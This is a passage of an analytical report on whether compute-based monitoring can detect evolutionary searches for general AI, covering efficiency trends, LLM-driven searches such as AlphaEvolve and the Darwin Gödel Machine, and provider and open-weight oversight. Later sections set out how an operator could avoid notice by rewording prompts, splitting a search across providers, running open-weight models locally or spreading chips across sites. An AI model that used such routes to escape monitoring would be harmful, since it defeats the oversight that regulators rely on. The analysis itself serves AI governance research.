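Predicting text is some way from what people use AI for. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k × ln F + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used families of Meta's Llama language models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

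The main weakness is the uncertainty in k, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. The three Llama families gave values of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when the researchers followed the most compute-efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing AI result falls. The author fitted trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after initial training. The median fall across capability levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's own judgment was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60-fold. For the following year, the author forecast a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval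 from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Later work has not narrowed the range. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 papers and wrote the Epoch AI essay, now guesses that the requirement falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6-fold for a fixed dataset and model size. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3-fold, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but it uses the prices charged for running open models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

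### The worked decline

The from-scratch case's compute requirement must fall 10,000-fold to reach the population case's 10^26 FLOP. If it falls by the same factor every year, this takes 4 / log10(factor) years. The last column shows how long the population case would take to fall 100-fold, to 10^24 FLOP.

| Source | Yearly fall | From-scratch case, 10^30 to 10^26 | Population case, 10^26 to 10^24 |
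|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 19.6 years | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60-fold | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |

At the end of the decline, the from-scratch search would need 32,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 320 million, and the population search would need 320 instead of 32,000. The cost falls even faster because chips also improve. If efficiency triples each year and chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the from-scratch search's notional rent drops from $1.4 trillion to $140 million in just over six years.

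The search would also stop standing out well before its compute requirement fell to 10^26 FLOP, because ordinary training runs are growing. If those runs grow fivefold a year, they would match the search's requirement by 2030 even if that requirement stayed constant. If the requirement also falls threefold a year, the gap shrinks 15-fold a year and disappears in 2028.

The growth of ordinary models is a reason to raise legal compute thresholds, but the falling compute requirement of searches is a reason to lower them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP for the first reason. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but has no formula for doing so. A higher threshold would spare routine commercial models from the heavier duties, but more searches would fall below it as they came to need less compute.

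A 10,000-fold saving is also more than anyone has observed directly. Extrapolating the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 gives a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they caution that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

### Why a search may not follow the trend

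All the rates in the table come from language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote. A from-scratch search might learn mainly in simulated worlds, so it would benefit less from improvements in text data.

Those improvements may account for most of the progress. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold, yet the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with filtered and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Distillation can also greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and needed only 3% of its training compute.

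The first successful search could not use distillation this way, because no earlier system of the same ability would exist to learn from. MIRI's 60-fold rate might describe how quickly others could repeat a success, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the first success becomes feasible. Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate may be closer for a from-scratch search, since it excludes gains from better data.

Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. According to the Epoch AI essay, the modern transformer cut the compute needed in the paper's experiments by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000,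 but this is a long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

If savings grow with scale, a search over tiny candidates like POET's walkers gains little from them, while the candidates in the population and from-scratch cases are large enough to benefit. An operator who shrinks the candidates to avoid attention would therefore lose some of the efficiency that was supposed to make a small search possible.

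Reinforcement learning resembles open-ended search more closely than text prediction does. A 2021 study by Dorner, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that the amount of practice the best methods needed to reach a given score in Atari games and simulated robot tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. This is a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.6-fold. That range is similar to the language-model estimates, but it doesn't show how fast the compute requirement fell, because a program can reach the same score with less practice by doing more calculation on each game.

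The estimated rate also depends on the performance target. A study of image classifiers found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that such results depend on the score researchers choose. Better algorithms seem to matter more when the target is harder, because early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it. General AI is an extreme example, since no search has reached it with any amount of compute.

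### Weight sharing

The largest saving in architecture search came from parameter sharing. Hieu Pham and colleagues, including Zoph and Le, introduced it in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) and called their method ENAS.

Zoph and Le's original search trained each of its 12,800 candidates separately and then threw the weights away. ENAS instead builds one large network that contains every option, and each candidate is a path through it. Candidates that use the same operation in the same layer share the weights for that operation. If a network has 12 layers and six possible operations for each, there are about 2.2 billion possible candidates but only 72 sets of weights, one for each operation in each layer.

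The search alternates between two steps.

1. The outer loop picks a path, and the program trains the weights along it on a small batch of data. It repeats this with many different paths.
2. The program freezes the weights, scores a number of paths on data held back from training, and adjusts the outer loop to favor the choices that scored well.

Scoring a candidate requires only running it, so the whole search uses about as much compute as training one large network. At the end, the engineers train the best path from scratch. ENAS took less than 16 hours on one graphics chip. Pham and colleagues reported that this was less than a thousandth of the compute used by earlier searches, and that the resulting image classifier was almost as accurate as the best one those searches had found.

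If the 1,000 candidates in the population case were all paths through one network, a thousandfold saving might reduce the search to about 10^23 FLOP. That is 32 H100s running for 90 days, at a rent of $140,000. The chips would fit in four servers, which would not be noticeable in satellite images or to an electricity company.

Later research cast doubt on how well the method chooses. Training different candidates pulls their shared weights in different directions, so a good candidate can score badly because its weights suit others better. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing candidates at random, with early stopping, did at least as well as ENAS on the two benchmarks they tested. Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues then compared several search methods with random choice and found little difference on average. They also trained candidates separately and found that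 the scores from shared weights did not reflect the true ranking.

ENAS may therefore have done well partly because people had already designed a space in which most candidates were good. Nobody knows of such a space for general AI, where a search that ranks candidates badly could miss the rare one that works. Weight sharing also requires candidates that fit inside one network and, like inherited weights, helps little in a search for learning rules. Weight sharing could reduce the visibility of the population case much more than that of the from-scratch case.

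### Who benefits when less compute is enough

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better system.

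The access effect weakens the visibility argument because, however much compute a capability requires at first, someone will eventually be able to produce it with hardware that attracts no attention. The performance effect partly offsets this. The biggest spenders benefit from the same improvements, so they should still reach each new level of performance first, and their clusters are the easiest to see. Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities will probably first appear at a few large developers, and that watching the largest clusters will remain useful even as costs fall.

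Governments would then have a limited period in which to prepare before others caught up. A group that can afford a hundredth of the leader's compute could repeat the leader's result after 4.2 years if the compute requirement fell 3-fold a year, or after a year and a half at the 20-fold rate that MIRI's author expects. The leaders will have better systems by then. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. But a group that has reproduced a dangerous system can do harm with it even if the leaders have a better one.

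Pilz and colleagues recommend using the interval to build defenses and to control other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment. They admit this could fail if a model lets individuals cause enormous damage or cannot be controlled. A responsible company that refuses to deploy such a model only delays the problem, because the cost of making another keeps falling. This matters for population-based search because Clune expects the systems it produces to be especially hard to understand.

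The prediction by Pilz and colleagues that large developers will reach new capabilities first has exceptions. Some dangerous systems may need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and they think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Their model also treats compute as the main determinant of capability. If Clune is right that an AI-generating algorithm depends on finding the right combination of parts, a small group could find that combination before a large company does.

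Even if a large company is the first to run such a search, the search could go unnoticed among its other research. Regulators would know which company to question, but they would still need access to its experiments.

### Searches that improve their own training code

So far, researchers have improved efficiency from outside the search. A search could also find better training code and then use it. Google has already used AlphaEvolve, a search that starts from pretrained models, to save some of the company's computing.

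Recursive, a start-up founded by former researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other laboratories, is built around this idea. Chowdhry's *Recursive* (2026) reports that the company came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million from investors, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) says the founding team's earlier work includes AI-generating algorithms. At $2 per chip-hour, the $410 million agreement would buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or three population cases. The public knows about this purchase because the companies chose to announce it.

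Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. Recursive tested the system on three benchmarks.

| Task | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip (error in bits per byte) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
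| Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 low-level chip programs (1.0 is the estimated hardware limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

On the first task, Recursive's code reached an earlier benchmark result about 1.3 times faster than the previous best code. 35 successive gains of that size could cut a search's compute requirement by a factor of 10,000. With gains the size of the one on the second task, it would take about 330. The gains from faster chip programs are limited, because a search that already runs at 40% of a chip's top speed can become at most 2.5 times faster.

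Recursive says it ran the first search on H100s and tested the result on a newer chip, a B200, but doesn't give the number of chips or the hours they ran. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the improvements saved more compute than it took to find them.

Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, did disclose the compute for a comparable project, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). For two weeks, it let two commercial coding agents search for better training settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours on H200s, which are H100s with more memory. That is roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP at the speed assumed for an H100. The best result cut the number of training steps by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

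If that saving carried over to larger models, it would offset the compute used to find it after 700,000 chip-hours of training. The population case takes about 69 million chip-hours, so its operator would save 1.4 million, a hundred times what the improvement took to find. A small search would never recover the compute used to find the improvement. But the saving may not carry over at all. Prime Intellect later tested 18 models in 153 runs on the same kind of task and said in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it lacked strong conviction that the resulting methods would scale.

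Whether such a search could keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Economists of AI measure this by the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If that number is above 1, each round of improvements makes the next round faster, and progress can speed up without new chips, while if it is below 1, progress slows. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

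If efficiency gains appear only at large scale, this kind of takeoff would be harder to hide, because the search would keep needing a large cluster to discover and use them. If most gains also work at small scale, the operator could shrink the cluster as the code improved, but may prefer to keep it and test more candidates. In Amazon's announcement, Jason Bennett, who runs its cloud business for start-ups, says that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute". Bennett has a commercial interest in that claim, but Recursive's spending so far is consistent with it. He also expects parallel experiments to turn months of research into days, which would leave outsiders less time to react even if the cluster remained easy to spot.

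## Searches that start from pretrained models

The coding agents in Prime Intellect's experiment could already program when the search began, because their developers had trained them on huge amounts of text and code. A search that uses such a model to propose candidates starts with much of what a search from scratch has to discover. It may also avoid most of the compute that a search from scratch needs, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice.

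### How a language model drives a search

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts the search may change. The user also supplies a scoring program that returns one or more numbers. The search then runs in a loop.

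1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model answers with edits, each of which gives a piece of old code and its replacement. Applying them to the parent produces a child.
4. The scoring program runs the child and measures how well it does.
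5. The search stores the child and its score in the database.

The outer loop still selects candidates, as in any evolutionary search, but a language model, rather than a random process, generates the changes. The model's weights stay fixed, so the database holds everything gained from the search.

In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt contains an earlier image classifier that scored 79.6% and the current one, which scores 86.2%. The model's reply notes that the current network has only three blocks of layers. It proposes using six and adding weight decay, a standard way to stop a network from memorizing its training examples. A human engineer might well have suggested the same changes.

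If the search kept only its best programs, the database would soon fill with near copies of one idea. Many systems therefore keep several separate populations, called islands, that exchange programs only occasionally. Another method sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each, so a weak program survives if no similar program is better, and one of its descendants may be very good. ShinkaEvolve, a system from Sakana AI, also rejects near-duplicates before scoring them, which improved results substantially for the same number of candidates (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025).

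### Why informed changes need fewer trials

Suppose three particular changes would improve a program, but only if made together. If there are 1,000 possible changes, a search that picks three at random will find the right combination about once in 170 million tries. Selection can't guide the search, because one or two of the changes without the rest bring no improvement. A language model trained on other programs that use the three changes together might propose them once in 100 tries.

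Also, most random edits to real programs produce code that does not run. This matters a lot in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Researchers had evolved warriors by random mutation for decades, but most of their methods worked only in small versions of the game. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial language model, to write the mutations. Citing earlier research, they say a language model can speed up such a search by orders of magnitude.

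Without search, a warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors. The researchers ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each human warrior. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human ones, although any single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them. In a second experiment, each new warrior had to beat all the previous winners, and the warriors gradually improved against opponents they had never faced. Larger language models were not significantly better in preliminary tests, so the researchers could use a smaller, cheaper one.

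The same pattern appears in the practical problem of dividing a mobile network's capacity among groups of users. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gave each method 64 proposals from the same model. Asking the model repeatedly improved the results little after the first few answers, while evolution kept improving them.

The number of trials these searches need has fallen quickly. Google DeepMind (2023) credited FunSearch with the first discoveries made by a language model on open mathematical problems. FunSearch needed millions of samples to evolve functions of up to 10 or 20 lines. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can evolve files of several hundred lines. ShinkaEvolve needed 150 candidates to beat AlphaEvolve's published result on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as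 possible.

Compute falls by less than the number of samples when each sample uses a larger model and more tokens. FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve uses large models with long prompts. If the number of samples falls 1,000-fold, from two million to 2,000, but the new model has 20 times as many weights and handles ten times as many tokens per sample, compute falls only fivefold.

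Published candidate counts can also leave out much of the work. ShinkaEvolve's main run allowed the circles to overlap by about a millionth. The researchers could remove the overlap afterwards by shrinking each circle slightly, but the search needed more candidates when they enforced exact rules from the start. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution or Illusion?* that papers usually report a single budget, often with one run. They compared three search strategies on five common tasks, and on one task the strategy that looked worst after one run was the best after 40. A researcher who needs 40 runs of 150 candidates to get a good result has used 6,000 candidates, even if the paper's title or abstract gives a smaller number. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, also name differences between runs and the price of model calls as the main obstacles to reliable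 progress.

### What these searches have achieved

The most relevant results reported in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) are savings in Google's own computing. The search found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important operation in training Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. In a training run of 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 10^24 FLOP, or 25,000 times the compute in the model-driven case. No outsider could have observed these gains, because Google got more work out of the same data centers.

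A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reported that the system took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. These are Google's own figures, and Google sells the product, but it also has little reason to deploy changes that don't work.

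*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that came closer to an AI-generating algorithm. The search evolves a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. At each step, it picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and rewrites its own code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

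The run had 80 iterations, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs and feature requests, up from 20% for the first agent. Its improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only the top agent would have missed it.

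The gains also carried over to other models. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers ran both agents on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19% of the problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. An operator can therefore search with an older, cheaper model and later apply the result to a stronger one.

But the underlying model probably matters more than the search. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) lists a very simple agent running on GPT-5 that solved 65% of SWE-bench's verified problems without any evolutionary search, at 28 cents per problem. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, two weeks of evolutionary search seems to have helped users less than a better pretrained model, which took a large training run to make.

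### Costs beside those of earlier searches

The table compares these searches with the four earlier ones that used no pretrained model. For the earlier searches, the cost shown is the price of renting enough H100s today to match the upper bound on their compute, at $2 per chip-hour and the same chip speed as before. The actual costs would be lower.

| Search | Pretrained model writes the candidates? | Cost | What the cost covers |
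|---|---|---|---|
| POET | No | $14 | All compute |
| Real and colleagues (2018) | No | $1,400 | All compute |
| Zoph and Le | No | $11,000 | All compute |
| Oh and colleagues, larger run | No | $42,000 | All compute |
| Typical run of 100 programs | Yes | $0.58 | Writing only |
| ShinkaEvolve, 30 training rules | Yes | $43 | Scoring only |
| AlphaEvolve, 6,400 game-playing programs | Yes | $5,400 | Writing only |
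| Group-Evolving Agents | Yes | $13,000 | Mostly scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | $22,000 | Mostly scoring |

The figure for a typical run uses token counts from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), which examined 121 runs. A run of 100 iterations made about 134 calls to a model, which read 1.7 million tokens and wrote 535,000. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lists the price used here, for the cheap open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. The AlphaEvolve figure comes from *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) and covers the search only until it found its best method. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine and estimates that either system would cost $13,000 in the paper's setup.

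The two groups cost about the same, so this evidence alone doesn't show that pretrained models have made searches cheaper. The older searches look cheap partly because chips have improved and partly because they trained very small networks. But the two groups had different tasks. A search that started from random code would have to discover programming before it could fix a bug in somebody else's software, and no one has a credible estimate of what that would take. The closest comparison is the from-scratch case, with its notional rent of $1.4 trillion, but that search aims at general AI, unlike any of the searches in the table.

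### Compute that somebody else spent earlier

The counterargument to visibility is that someone else already did the compute-heavy pretraining for another purpose, so the search itself adds little that outsiders can see.

The pretrained model was trained before the search began, so a regulator watching data centers during the search would see nothing unusual. Another company did the training, and the regulator may know that company well but have never heard of the person running the search. The company trained the model for general use by millions of customers, so the training gave no hint that anyone would use the model to evolve AI systems.

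Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the assumption that capable AI always needs a huge, visible cluster "Big Compute". The assumption still holds for training the original model, but not for later searches that start from it. Kembery also describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which bigger frontier models help researchers find methods that need less compute, making small projects more capable.

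The model-driven case assumed that the model reads and writes 10,000 tokens for each of 10,000 programs. The published token counts show that 10,000 tokens per program was too low. The typical run above used about 22,000, and the game-playing search used about 133,000, mostly because the model reasoned at length and had to repair programs that failed to compile. The table still assumes 200 billion weights per token and, for the first row, that half the tokens are read and half written.

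| Tokens per program | Compute for 10,000 programs | H100 time | At Gemini 3.5 Flash prices | At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (original assumption) | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 28 hours | $525 | $38 |
| 22,000 (typical run) | 9 × 10^19 FLOP | 62 hours | $740 | $58 |
| 133,000 (game-playing search) | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | 370 hours | $8,400 | $590 |

Even the largest version takes less than 1/180,000 of the compute in the population case. It uses about 520 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in three weeks. A thousand such searches would together add about 0.1% to the compute that went into Grok 4. These searches are also likely to get cheaper, because researchers now design the systems to save money. *FrugalEvo* (2026), for example, defines the goal as finding the best program for a fixed budget and judges a method by how much its results improve with each dollar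 spent.

Defenders of the visibility argument can point out that when the pretrained model is a frontier model, its own training was visible. This gives governments some control. They can learn that a powerful model is coming, test its ability to drive searches, and decide whether its developer may sell access or publish the weights. However, they have to decide before anyone knows what people will search for. One training run can support any number of later searches, so governments that observe it can tell when such searches become possible but not whether one is under way.

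### When scoring costs more than proposing

The estimates above leave out scoring, which is often the larger part of the total cost. *Group-Evolving Agents* reports that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems costs $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Benchmark testing is the main cost of both self-improving coding agents in the first table.

ShinkaEvolve searched for a better rule for spreading work evenly among the parts of a "mixture-of-experts" language model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. To score each candidate rule, the researchers trained a small model on 2.1 billion tokens, with 82 million weights in use per token. By the six-FLOP rule of thumb, each run takes about 10^18 FLOP, or 250 times the compute assumed for writing a program in the model-driven case. This limited the search to 30 candidates. The researchers then tested the best rule in training runs of a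 larger model, each of which took about twice as much compute as all 30 small runs together.

Novikov and colleagues think it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on scoring each candidate, because AlphaEvolve needs so few candidates. If these were H100 hours, scoring 10,000 candidates would take a million chip-hours, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The search would need about 460 chips for 90 days, draw 0.65 MW and cost $2 million. It would use 35,000 times as much compute as the original estimate for a model-driven search, but the cluster would take up only a small part of an ordinary data center.

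A search for general AI could need far longer tests. A year-long test takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, so scoring 10,000 candidates would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the population case. Starting from pretrained models doesn't shorten a test whose length depends on the trait being measured. AlphaEvolve can save compute by giving hard tests only to candidates that pass easy ones, but this has the same drawback as early stopping.

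When scoring candidates takes a lot of compute, a language model can still reduce the total by proposing better ones. If this cut the population case from 1,000 candidates to 30, its compute would fall to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the number of chips it needs would fall from 32,000 to fewer than 1,000. If it cut the from-scratch case from a million candidates to 1,000, the search would still take 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as training Grok 4 took. Both reductions are hypothetical, but ShinkaEvolve's results make the cut to 30 plausible for adjusting a known design, which is much easier than finding a new kind of mind.

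### What the model's provider can see

Anyone who runs a search on a commercial model sends every prompt to the provider, so the provider could notice a search that can't be detected from chip or electricity use. Ansari describes proposals that would make providers identify their customers, as banks must, and record their usage. The idea comes from cloud computing, where a customer who trains a large model rents many chips for a long time. Customers of language models instead send enormous numbers of small requests, often from automated programs.

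Each prompt in a search contains a program and its score and asks for a better version, and much of the wording stays the same throughout the run. A provider could look for this pattern, although an operator could easily reword the prompts. A typical run makes 134 calls, a volume that would hardly stand out among requests from ordinary programming tools.

An operator can also split a search among several model providers. ShinkaEvolve chooses among several models for each proposal and learns which ones produce the best improvements. In the circle-packing problem it used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company saw the whole search. This feature was meant to improve results, but it would also help someone who wanted to avoid attention.

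Someone who detects a search may also still not know whether it is dangerous. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced AlphaEvolve as a service on Google Cloud, and the service became generally available in July 2026. Google hosts these searches, so it knows which customers run them and can potentially learn why. Many of the searches are harmless. The payments company Klarna, for example, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. A rule that flagged every search for better AI training methods would flag Klarna's, and someone would then have to decide which cases deserved a closer look.

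Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor and control AI after training and finds that 15 already have the necessary technology in commercial use, but only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium technical ability. None would be adequate against a capable government that served the model itself. Provider checks could therefore catch a careless customer, and perhaps discourage others, but they would be weakest against the operators who worry governments most. Reading customers' prompts also intrudes on their privacy more than recording how many chips they rent does.

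### Open-weight models

No provider sees the search if the operator runs the language model on their own hardware. They can do this with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

The largest version of the model-driven case would take about two days on a server with eight H100s at the assumed speed, and under three weeks at a tenth of that speed. The operator needs no account with an AI company and sends no prompts to anyone. If the operator rents the server, the cloud company has a record of a customer using eight chips, but there is no such record if the operator owns it.

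The software is available too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source systems that other developers released after AlphaEvolve, which is not public. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. In its tests, open-weight models also gave good results for their cost. AlphaEvolve's scores on those problems came from an earlier publication, so the comparison doesn't show that the open system would beat Google's current version.

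A four-month lag means that keeping the strongest models behind a provider delays unobserved searches by about four months. The figure is an average over general capabilities, and open models could be further behind or closer at proposing code changes. The estimate also assumes that companies keep publishing their weights. A government could restrict future releases, but it couldn't recall weights people have already downloaded. Even if all new releases stopped, operators could keep using today's models indefinitely to search for the same kind of improvement.

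Searches that start from an open-weight model are the strongest case against visibility, because the whole search can run on one server. Training the model took a large run, but its developer did that as part of its ordinary business and cannot know who later downloads a copy or what they do with it.

### Why the results have been narrow

A search that uses little compute is worrying only if it can produce something important. So far, these searches have found better algorithms, mathematical constructions, chip designs and agent software. None has produced a new kind of AI that learns for itself, which an AI-generating algorithm would have to produce.

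All of these searches depend on a scoring program. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, and Lange and colleagues say that ShinkaEvolve works only on problems with a well-defined numerical goal, which a human expert has to specify. Checking whether a new learning system is generally intelligent is harder than checking whether circles overlap, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. A poor test of intelligence would reward candidates that are good only at the test.

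Choosing the goal can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve. These experts spent many months adjusting the problem and the scoring until the system produced valid solutions, because they often didn't realize they had forgotten to rule something out until a candidate exploited it. The low prices in the tables don't include this time. An operator who needs experts for months also has to hire or consult people who may talk about the project, although a handful of experts is much harder to notice than a data center.

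These limits could weaken. Language models already help judge candidates in some systems, for instance by grading how simple a program is. Lange and colleagues suggest that models could also invent the tasks, which would cover part of what Clune calls generated environments. Narrow results can still matter a great deal if they speed up AI research, since that could help someone build general AI sooner. Google's 1% saving on Gemini and Recursive's faster training code both came from searches that scored candidates automatically.

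Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at improving itself. Their results partly support this, since a version in which the original agent made all the changes soon stopped improving. But every agent used the same frozen model, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive never changed. The search could improve the tools around the model, but the model's knowledge and reasoning limited what those tools could do.

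### Retraining the base model

The search could get past this limit by changing the model too. Zhang and colleagues propose that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this out because it would take too much compute.

If each of the 80 agents trained a new model of GPT-4's size, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP per model, the search would take 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train Grok 4. Finishing in 90 days would require about 520,000 H100s and over 700 MW, which only the largest data centers can supply. If each agent instead fine-tuned an existing model with 1% of that compute, the search would need about 5,200 chips and 7 MW. An outsider would have trouble noticing such a cluster, though the company renting out the chips would know.

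An operator could also retrain rarely, running many searches with a frozen model and then training one new model that includes all the improvements. That training run would be as large and as visible to outsiders as any other frontier training run. But it would look like the training of an ordinary new model, and the searches that improved it would already be over.

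## Searches spread across many sites

The footprint estimates so far mostly assume that a search runs on chips in one place. Ordinary training works better this way because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data. In a population-based search the chips exchange far less, so the operator has less need for a single large cluster, the setup outsiders find most easily.

### Why ordinary training keeps its chips together

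Suppose many groups of chips train one language model with 70 billion weights. In the simplest arrangement, each group holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After every batch, each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows in which direction and by how much to change each weight. The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before starting the next batch.

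The gradient has one number per weight, so it takes up 140 GB at two bytes per number. A connection of one gigabit per second needs about 19 minutes to send that much. If the run has 100,000 batches, sending one gradient per batch would take three and a half years, not counting the time for calculation. The network links of a server in a modern AI cluster can be about 3,000 times faster and send the same gradient in under half a second. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) write in *Covenant-72B* that companies build such expensive, tightly connected clusters because of this exchange at every step.

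The candidates in a population don't need to exchange anything while they train. In the population case, each of the 1,000 candidates needs about 32 of the search's 32,000 chips for 90 days, and only those 32 chips have to work closely together. When a candidate finishes, the outer loop needs only its score, which takes up a few bytes. If the next generation inherits trained weights, the winners' weights must be sent too. A network with 10 billion weights takes up 20 GB, which the same connection can send in under three minutes, and this happens once per generation instead of once per batch.

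### Evolution strategies

A method called evolution strategies needs almost as little communication, even though all its candidates contribute to a single network. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes how to run it on more than a thousand processors, or workers, at once. Each worker starts with the same weights and has a copy of every other worker's random seed, a number that lets a computer reproduce the same "random" sequence. The workers then repeat four steps.

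1. Each worker uses its own seed to generate a small random change to the weights.
2. It runs the altered network on the task and records the score.
3. It sends the score to all the other workers.
4. It regenerates everyone else's changes from their seeds, multiplies each change by its score, and adds the results to the shared weights.

In symbols, the last step is

new weights = old weights + α × (1 / nσ) × Σ (F × ε)

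where n is the number of workers, ε is a worker's random change, σ sets the size of the changes, F is the score, and α controls how far the weights move.

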